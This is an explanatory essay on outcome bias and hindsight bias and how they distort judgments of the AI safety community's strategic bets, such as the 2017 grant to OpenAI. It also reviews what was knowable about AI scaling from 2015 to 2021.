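# Outcome bias in judging the AI safety community's strategic decisions

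## What outcome bias is and how it was measured

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the result reveals nothing new about what the decider could have known. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly using hypothetical decisions by doctors and gamblers. It matters for the history of AI safety because people worried about advanced AI made some very large bets between 2015 and 2026, and others now praise or condemn those bets largely because of what happened afterward.

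In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a large American funder, recommended $30 million for the AI laboratory OpenAI in a deal that included a board seat. Hoffman soon objected, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that the laboratory probably drew attention and money away from the real safety problem. In July 2023, when OpenAI was famous for ChatGPT, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented under the forum post *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) that the OpenAI grant was "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, measured by its impact.

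Two people with different views wrote those verdicts, so the contrast doesn't show that either was biased. Greenblatt was talking about the grant's impact, and Hoffman wrote before it could have had much. But a reader who accepts a claim about whether the money did good or harm can easily conclude from it that giving the money was wise or foolish, which is a separate question.

The second question is about decision quality, meaning how good a choice was given the options, information and time the person had at the time. Someone who turns down a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1,000 on tails has chosen well, even if the coin lands heads.

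Hindsight bias is a related but different error, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. It is the belief, after learning a result, that the result was more predictable beforehand than it was. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives the example of a patient who sues because her doctor missed a tumour on an X-ray. A second doctor, looking at a later X-ray that clearly shows the tumour, testifies that the first should have spotted it.

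Hindsight bias is misjudging how likely an outcome was after learning what happened, while outcome bias is letting the result sway one's judgment of how good the decision was. Someone can still believe that an operation carried an 8% risk of death and yet think less of the surgeon because the patient died, which is outcome bias without hindsight bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguished two ways a result can affect the evaluation of a decision. It can change the judged probability of the outcome, which then changes the evaluation, or it can change the evaluation directly. In ordinary life both can happen at once, and the errors can add up. To observe the direct effect alone, an experimenter has to hold the probabilities fixed.

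### The operation and the gamble

Baron and Hershey did this by stating the odds in the question. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Pilot work had suggested that 8% made the choice feel hard. His physician goes ahead with the operation, which succeeds in one version and kills the man in another.

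The students rated the decision from 3, "clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable", down to −3, "incorrect and inexcusable", and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking. Since the two versions differ only in the ending, any gap between their ratings counts as outcome bias. The gap averaged 0.70 points across the seven matched pairs of cases. Students rated the success higher in 44% of the individual comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would shrink the gap.

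The experimenters asked the last eight students whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. All seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

In medical cases, it is hard to rule out knowledge beyond what the description states, so the third experiment used a choice about money. A young man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. The gamble was worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also varied with the outcome of the gamble when he declined it. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when he learned that it would have won.

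In part of the last experiment, students trusted a lucky classmate more than one who had reasoned better. The students, who were taking a class on decision making, imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card paying each $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, won, and then switched to the half-red deck. This was poor reasoning, because drawing a red card is some evidence that the unknown deck has a lot of them. In another condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, lost, and switched, which was sensible. After the wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

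It is less clear why people do this. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, and they tested the idea by asking students how much each argument mattered. The pattern appeared for physicians' decisions and for gambles actually played, but not for patients' decisions, so it can explain only part of the bias. Some students seemed to treat luck as a trait. One wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others assumed that bad results come from bad decisions, a rule that works well enough most of the time, but they applied it to a case designed so that the result gave no evidence about the quality of the decision.

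Twenty students is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, then repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw just one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. Before giving a rating, everyone had to answer four questions correctly, including one on the percentage of patients who die.

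| Who decided to operate | Study | Mean rating, success | Mean rating, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Psychologists usually measure such gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here d was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. These are big effects, but they come from a single story. Every group was also told how the operation turned out, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap is credit for success and how much is blame for failure. People who read of a failure still gave an average rating above zero, meaning that on the whole they thought the operation was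 a reasonable choice, but they disagreed about it far more than people who read of a success.

One result in the replication seems inconsistent with the original study. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether the outcome should count, the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people said it probably or definitely should not. So most participants did not violate their own standards by showing the "bias", though some may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which should count. The 44 are a better test, and they still rated successes higher, with a d of 0.64, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. This is still the second time that people who said outcomes should not count were found to be using them.

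### A war with four endings

In the classic measurement of hindsight bias, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He chose this war because hardly anyone would know how it ended. The passage gave each side some advantages. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

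One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added sentence saying how the war ended. Each of the four got a different ending, so three of the endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage. The English-speaking students gave the following estimates.

| Ending | Group told no ending | Group told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
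| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the design six times in all, with other students and three other stories, which made 24 comparisons. Students who were told an ending rated it more probable in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a follow-up, he asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the shift was still 9.2 points. The shift was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess what uninformed people had answered.

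The students also rated how much each sentence of the passage mattered. Those who had read that the British won rated the line about officers learning caution 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among students given no ending and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. The ending had changed which facts looked important. This is arguably a worse problem than the shift in the percentages for anyone who reads old memos to find out what an organisation should have seen coming.

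### How large hindsight bias is, and whether warnings help

Later reviews suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of .17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. A correlation of .17 converts to a d of about 0.35, so the two reviews roughly agree. Both found larger effects for almanac-style trivia questions, and the Guilbault review found smaller ones for real events and case histories, which are more relevant here.

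Replications of Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a d of 0.60, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found a d of only 0.12. Two failures don't overturn a literature of several hundred papers, but they are a reason not to assume the 10.8-point effect holds generally.

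Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias found effects no smaller than other studies did. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about making people explain how things could have gone otherwise. When physicians who already knew the correct diagnosis had to give a reason for each alternative diagnosis, their hindsight bias shrank but did not vanish. This is compatible with the result from Guilbault and colleagues, who pooled studies of many different remedies. Roese and Vohs add that two or three alternatives work best, because people who struggle to think of a tenth tend to conclude that the actual result was bound to happen.

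The bias may also depend on a person's role in the decision. People who controlled a decision that went badly tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders are more inclined to say that they knew all along. This is a proposal for reconciling conflicting studies rather than a settled result. If it holds, people who made a failed bet will remember the failure as less foreseeable than it seemed at the time, and people who watched them make it will remember it as more foreseeable.

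### The people and organisations in the cases

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders and organisations working to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It has no single decision-maker, so "the community decided" always means that a particular board, donor or employee decided. Dewey (2017), who then ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, divided the field's worries into strategic risks, about how powerful actors will react to advanced AI, and misalignment risks, about whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. Alignment research addresses misalignment risks by trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

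Open Philanthropy has been the community's largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, said at a 2017 Open Philanthropy research event that it began in 2012 as GiveWell Labs, part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*, it had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025, much of it to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Longterm Wiki lists it under that name.

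The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, long before AI risk was a respectable subject. For most of its history it worked on the mathematical theory of alignment. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received from the same funder that year.

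OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, noted in its record of the 2017 grant that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art. Such work is capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its stated purpose. This is the main reason people argued over giving safety money to OpenAI. An early OpenAI announcement lists Karnofsky on the board with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. The board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him later that month.

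Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. The company makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI. According to Longterm Wiki, it had a valuation of $380 billion and annualised revenue of $19 billion by March 2026.

### From vignettes to history

None of these organisations ever had a known probability like the 8% given to participants in the experiment. The laboratory method depends on that number, because participants who know the true odds can learn nothing from the outcome about whether the physician chose well. Nobody in 2017 could look up the chance that a board seat would make an AI laboratory more careful. Fischhoff saw the same difficulty in his Gurkha war example, and remarked that there is no unequivocal way to assign a probability to a unique event. If someone claims that the chance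 of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, no one can prove otherwise.

This limits what we can infer from the experiments about any particular critic. Someone who thinks less of the OpenAI grant today than in 2017 may be showing outcome bias, or may have learned something about what the funder knew or neglected to find out, and we can't tell which from the lower rating alone. The vignettes also had two options and a clear outcome. The bypass patient lives or dies, whereas people still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant turned out well, let alone what else the money could have bought.

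Baron and Hershey thought that when a decision turns out badly, it may help to work through it again from the decision maker's position at the time. For the AI cases, this means going back to dated grant pages, emails and blog posts. These documents show what someone wrote and when, but not how much a given sentence stood out to its first readers. Fischhoff's evidence suggests that a reader who knows the outcome will judge this poorly.

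## When a result is fair evidence about a decision

Old memos and grant pages record only part of what decision-makers knew. A funder who has spent weeks talking to a laboratory's staff forms impressions that never reach the grant page. This missing knowledge is the best argument against ignoring results altogether. The psychology experiments were designed to exclude it, and Baron and Hershey recognised how unusual that is. They called whatever only the decider knows "Actor Information", and accepted that an outcome can be a legitimate clue to it. They thought it reasonable to presume, in the absence of other information, that a space shuttle accident came from bad decisions.

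### What a result can reveal

*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) describes an American police officer who approached a car with a robbery suspect in the passenger seat. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The officer later said the driver had made a "quick movement", as if going for a weapon. Other witnesses disputed this, and a search of the body found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer couldn't have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it was relevant to what sort of movement the driver had made and whether the officer was telling the truth.

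Under Wittlin's test, a result is fair evidence if it is more likely under one side's account than under the other's. Suppose an officer says a man moved as if drawing a gun, but the man turns out to be unarmed. An armed man is more likely than an unarmed one to move that way, so the absence of a gun is some evidence against the officer's description. A jury can use that evidence to work out what the officer saw without blaming him for not knowing whether the man had a gun in his coat.

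*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) gives two conditions for using a result to judge what someone else knew. The person may have been in a position to know the odds, and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they learned in it. Both conditions often hold for people who run companies and foundations.

The philosopher Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, goes further and argues that hindsight bias itself is often rational. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so learning that something happened should raise one's confidence that the evidence pointed that way. He thinks this holds even for someone who has all the evidence, if they are unsure how to read it. Suppose someone half-remembers a statistical formula for the chance that a person exposed to a chemical will get cancer. One version of the formula gives 99.9%, and another gives 0.1%. On learning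 that the person did get cancer, one should lean toward the first version. Hedden concedes that people can adjust too much. His argument justifies some shift in Fischhoff's students, but gives no reason to think they shifted by the right amount.

In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) objected that Hershey and Baron's defence of judging decisions by their outcomes relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of that fallacy is concluding that someone who failed must be careless because careless people fail. But a failure can make carelessness somewhat more likely without proving it, and with a few assumptions it is easy to calculate how much more likely.

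### How far a failure should change an opinion

Suppose careful deciders succeed 60% of the time and careless ones 40%, and a given decider is equally likely to be either. If 100 of each make one bet, 40 careful deciders and 60 careless ones fail. Careful deciders account for 40 of the 100 failures, so one failure lowers the chance that a decider was careful from 50% to 40%. That change is real but small compared with the blame that a single famous failure tends to attract.

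For a longer record it is simpler to use odds. Each failure multiplies the odds that the decider was careful by 40/60, or 2/3, and each success multiplies them by 3/2. After seven failures and three successes, starting from even odds, this gives

(2/3)⁷ × (3/2)³ = (2/3)⁴ = 16/81.

Odds of 16 to 81 are a probability of 16/97, or about 16%. Someone with that record probably was careless, if the assumptions hold.

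This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed success rates of 60% and 40%, and nobody knows the real rates for AI strategy. If careful people succeed 52% of the time and careless people 48%, seven failures in ten decisions lower the probability that someone is careful only from 50% to 42%.

The calculation also assumes that the ten bets succeed or fail independently. They may not if they all depend on scaling, which means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and parameters. Suppose a funder backs ten research projects, each useful only if scaling soon stops working. If scaling keeps working, all ten fail together. The funder has misjudged only one question, so the chance that they were careful should fall to 40%, as it would after one failure. Counting ten independent failures would put it below 2%.

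Shared causes can even reverse the verdict. Suppose seven of a funder's ten bets failed because of scaling, while the other three, which were unrelated to scaling or each other, all succeeded. These results count as one failure and three successes, which *raises* the chance that the funder was careful to 69%. The same correction applies to praise. Someone who won ten bets on scaling has been right about one thing, so the chance that they were careful should be put at 60%, rather than the 98% that ten independent wins would justify. Real bets are usually only partly linked, because two projects that both need scaling to work can still fail separately for lack of good staff.

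### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-Based Giving*, an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky set out a philosophy of philanthropy in which funders expect failures. He compared a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with another of the same size that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he counted them as equally good. A funder who makes many such risky grants should expect most to fail, even if none of the grants was a mistake. At an Open Philanthropy research event in May 2017, he described ten big bets of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" while the tenth makes up for them all.

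Karnofsky's evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged in a footnote that these examples might reflect survivorship bias, since other philanthropists' failed projects are harder to find. He also noted that he had chosen the examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was good.

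If even careful funders rarely get hits, one failure is weak evidence about whether a funder is careful. Suppose careful funders get a hit from 10% of their grants and careless ones from 5%. One failure lowers the chance that a funder is careful from 50% to 49%, and ten straight failures lower it to 37%. It would take about 30 straight failures to reach the 16% of the earlier example. A single hit would raise the chance from 50% to 67%.

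One objection is that this reasoning can excuse anything. A careless funder can point to nine failures and say that a careful one would have had them too. Karnofsky also expected outsiders to see many good grants as the product of thin evidence and a closed circle of friends. He would not bar friends from advising him or seeking grants, though he wanted staff to disclose such connections to decision-makers. To distinguish this approach from arrogance, he said that a good hits-based funder admits uncertainty, works hard to understand the case against a grant, and doesn't deceive or coerce people. But these criteria all concern how the funder behaves, so no record of failed grants could count against a funder under them.

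In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) worried that hits-based giving without good selection would amount to giving at random, and offered $1,500 to anyone who would measure the hit rate of large foundations. By August 2017 he had concluded that too few foundations had public grant records for the project to work as planned.

A funder can answer the objection by stating in advance what would count as failure and how often it expects to fail. The essay's openness to grants that are "more than 90% likely to fail" doesn't establish how many failures would be too many. In an early post, Open Philanthropy more usefully asked that the funder be able to recognise a failure, document it, discuss it publicly and learn from it.

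According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began in early 2016 to put numerical probabilities on events that mattered for their grants. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 predictions, 743 of which staff had scored as true or false. The scored predictions had a Brier score of 0.217, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Perfect forecasts score 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so this is a bit better than guessing.

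These forecasts are a partial answer at best. Making them was optional, and people usually scored their own predictions. Many were about milestones, such as whether a grantee would hire staff within a few months, and a grant can meet every milestone and still turn out to have been a bad idea. Only 13% of the forecasts were about events four or more years away.

A further problem with applying the portfolio argument to AI companies is that "most of our bets will fail" is only reassuring if the failures are harmless. In Karnofsky's example, the worst that can happen is that the money achieves nothing. If the risky grant instead had a 90% chance of *causing* 600 deaths, it would on average cause 40 more deaths than it prevented. Karnofsky's essay tells funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, so this is an objection to careless use of the argument rather than to the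 essay.

### Luck and blame

Even when all the facts about a decision are known and everyone agrees on how careful it was, people disagree about whether the result should affect how much we blame the person who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. Most people would blame that driver more, even though both were equally careless.

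The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". Moral luck conflicts with the Control Principle, the idea that people deserve moral judgment only for what is under their control. Nagel thought the problem had no solution. If we stop blaming people for unlucky results, consistency seems to require that we also excuse them for their circumstances and characters, which they didn't choose either, and that would leave nothing to judge.

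Williams argued that success could justify, after the fact, a fictionalised Gauguin's choice to leave his family and pursue his art. Decision theorists believe nearly the opposite. David Enoch defends their view with the example of a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can assess how well she chose given the odds she faced, whether or not the ball goes in, and Enoch thinks we can judge people morally in the same way.

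Experiments by Kneer and Machery suggest that ordinary people are closer to Enoch's view than they appear. When participants compared two cases that differed only in the outcome, they tended to blame both people equally. Participants who read only one case assigned more blame when the harm was greater, almost entirely because they thought the person had been more negligent. They seem to have treated the harm as evidence of carelessness. Hedden and Sanchirico defend this inference, but people can easily take it too far.

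Courts give results much less weight in company law. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, a judge won't second-guess the decision, even one that looks "stupid" or "egregious" afterward, so long as the directors followed a rational process or acted in good faith.

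In 2009 the rule protected the directors of Citigroup, whose shareholders wanted them to pay personally for failing to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. The shareholders pointed to warning signs such as a falling housing market, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcy of several lenders. The court said these were public signs of a worsening economy and did not show that the directors had knowingly neglected their duties. The bank's risk committee had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The court thought it almost impossible to tell, after a huge loss, whether the directors had misjudged the risk or had judged it correctly and been unlucky.

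The rule determines who can be made to pay, not whether the directors decided well. Its purpose is to let directors take risks on behalf of investors who want higher returns. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because most people whom a dangerous system might harm never agreed to the risk. Critics of an AI safety decision also ask for much less than personal damages, so they don't need to prove bad faith.

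Williams's idea of "agent-regret" is easier to accept than his view of Gauguin. He thought that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own should feel a kind of regret that a bystander needn't, and may want to make amends. On this view, a funder whose reasonable bet did harm may owe something to the people affected.

### When an objection shows that a danger was visible

An objection made before the result was known avoids some of these difficulties. It can be direct evidence of how far a careful person could have foreseen the result from the information available at the time. But there are many critics, and people remember the ones who turned out to be right. If 50 people independently comment on a decision, and each has a 5% chance of predicting how it fails, there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

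So an objection should meet three conditions before it counts as proof that a danger was foreseeable:

- **It was public or it reached the deciders.** A worry in a private diary shows that someone could think of the danger, but the deciders can't be at fault for ignoring it. If they kept their plans secret, though, a lack of objections does little to excuse them, since outsiders had no chance to object.
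- **It named the mechanism that later operated.** "This will end badly" is compatible with almost any failure. A critic who says that a company will drop its safety commitments once it needs investors has made a claim that can fail, and if the company instead collapses because of fraud, the critic did not foresee it.
- **It came from people who did not object to everything.** Someone who opposes every large grant will have opposed all the bad ones. Their objection was equally likely whether the grant was good or bad, so it is no help in telling them apart, unless they gave an argument that the deciders could check for themselves.

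Even an objection that meets all three conditions shows only that the danger was visible. The decision-makers may have considered it, given it a 10% chance and gone ahead for good reasons, or they may never have discussed it. A record of their reply is often better evidence of which happened than the objection itself.

### Five questions

To judge one of the AI safety community's decisions without leaning too heavily on the result, one has to ask:

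1. **What were the options?** These include waiting, doing a smaller version and doing nothing, as long as they were really available.
2. **What information did the deciders have?** This covers what they knew and what they could have found out in the time they had. A result may be a clue to what they knew but never wrote down.
3. **What did people object to beforehand?** The objections have to meet the conditions above, and the deciders' replies matter too.
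4. **What was the process?** It matters who made the choice, what they stood to gain, whether they sought out disagreement and whether they said in advance what failure would look like.
5. **What would probably have happened otherwise?** This is the counterfactual. If another funder would have supplied the same money, the decision did less good or harm than it appears to have done, and a careful decider could often have estimated this before choosing.

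## What was known about scaling from 2015 to 2021

Several judgments of the AI safety community's decisions depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the rise of large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous collections of writing. If a careful reader in 2017 could have foreseen that these models would become powerful and profitable, the people who funded OpenAI that year knew, or should have known, what they were helping to build. If nobody could have foreseen it, much of the later credit and blame is hindsight. The models' power and profitability need to be assessed separately because the evidence about each arrived at different times.

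### Forecasts made in 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He called the 10% figure only moderately robust, but was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036.

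Karnofsky based little of this estimate on published evidence. The survey he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, implied a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). He suspected the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were early-career AI researchers and close friends of his. Since nobody had documented these conversations, he didn't expect the post to convince outsiders.

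Karnofsky thought that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, might need only one to three further breakthroughs of similar importance. He mostly cited progress in image recognition, speech recognition and game playing. On one image recognition benchmark, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. He also warned that unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow the whole field. Language models later acquired most of their abilities from unlabelled text. His post gave readers good reason to take AI seriously, but little reason to watch language models in particular.

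Karnofsky's estimate was not extreme by the standards of the field. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 people responded, 21% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years. This is a more demanding standard than Karnofsky's, so the average researcher's 10% forecast was arguably more aggressive than his.

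It is hard to know how seriously to take these answers. The respondents' 50% date was 45 years away for machines surpassing humans at all tasks but 122 years away for every occupation becoming automatable, although the two questions are logically very similar. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to surpass humans at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

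The survey also asked about specific milestones. These are some of the median forecasts, counted from 2016:

| Milestone | Years | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 33.0 | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 |
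| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 43.4 | 2059 |

Respondents considered each milestone separately, and nothing in their answers suggested that a single kind of system might learn to write essays, write code and do mathematics. Grace and colleagues published the survey in May 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy recommended the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the survey, so its staff may have seen the results early, but ordinary readers could not have.

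### Data and computing power, 2017 and 2018

By 2015 there was some evidence that models improve steadily with more training data. Amodei had led work at the Chinese company Baidu on a speech recognition system whose errors fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew. Michele Banko and Eric Brill had found a similar pattern in a language task in 2001. But nobody had established that the pattern held across most of deep learning.

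In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on increasingly large datasets in four fields, using roughly 50 years' worth of processor time. In each field the error followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the data by ten multiplied the error by the same factor each time. Changing a network's design raised or lowered the error overall but did not seem to change how steeply it fell as the data grew.

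How quickly errors fell with more data varied a lot by field. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues reported imply that ten times the data would cut errors by about half in image classification and speech recognition, and by a quarter in translation. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was −0.066, so ten times the data would cut the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, by only 14%. Halving it would take about 39,000 times the data. These error measures aren't strictly comparable, but Hestness and colleagues also concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. A reader in early 2018 could fairly have decided that more data would bring progress, but that language modeling would need much more of it than other fields.

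OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), posted on 16 May 2018, was about spending rather than performance. It reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. There are 12/3.4, or about 3.5, such doublings in a year, so the growth was

2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5 times a year.

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original version of the post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, or 10.8-fold growth a year. In both versions, training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, roughly the pace of computer chips, would have produced about sevenfold growth. Compute grew faster mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and kept paying for them.

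OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* was fairly cautious about whether growth in training compute would continue. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and expected cost to limit the growth eventually. But it considered it a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term.

Two months later, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He put the cost of the largest experiment, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. Experiments were growing much faster than chips were getting cheaper, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years. Even with government money and much cheaper hardware, the trend could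 last ten years at most.

The growth trend in computing power identified in 2018 did not last. A forum post from spring 2021, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the computing power used in the largest training run had less than doubled since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. An experiment on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times the computing power of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. Someone who had expected the 2018 trend to continue would have greatly overestimated how much computing power the leading laboratories were using by 2021, even if they were right that more of it would help.

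### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). GPT-2 could write surprisingly fluent paragraphs but was poor at most tasks it hadn't been specifically trained on. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it had answered only 4% of questions correctly on a test built from real search queries.

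The scaling law that people usually have in mind came in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models at OpenAI and found that loss fell smoothly with model size, data and computing power. With the best use of computing power C, the loss L was proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by

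10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

a reduction of about 11%. To halve the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

The exponent was about as unimpressive as Baidu's, but the pattern now held for the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, across roughly eight orders of magnitude of computing power. Kaplan and colleagues also found that details such as a network's depth and width hardly mattered compared with its size. This suggested that a laboratory with money could predictably improve its models without a new idea.

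"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its law would eventually break down, because the slowly growing training data could not support the improvement the law implied. It gave a rough estimate of 10,000 petaflop/s-days for when this would happen, which might be off by a factor of ten in either direction (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second).

OpenAI tested the trend further in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Training it took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days by the formula in Kaplan's paper, more than a third of the way to the estimated crossing point. Brown and colleagues found that the loss followed the power law for two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure.

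Not everyone had expected scaling to keep producing large gains. In April 2020, other researchers noted that doubling a model's size had improved the score by just 1.5 percentage points on a test that asks for the last word of a passage. They wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the best score on that test from 68% to 76% without any examples in its prompt, and to 86% with some.

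The independent writer Gwern Branwen drew the strongest public conclusion about scaling. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he began in May 2020 in response to GPT-3, argued that very large neural networks might develop general intelligence through scale alone, and that most laboratories weren't taking the possibility seriously. The essay focused more on the direction of progress than on when specific advances would happen.

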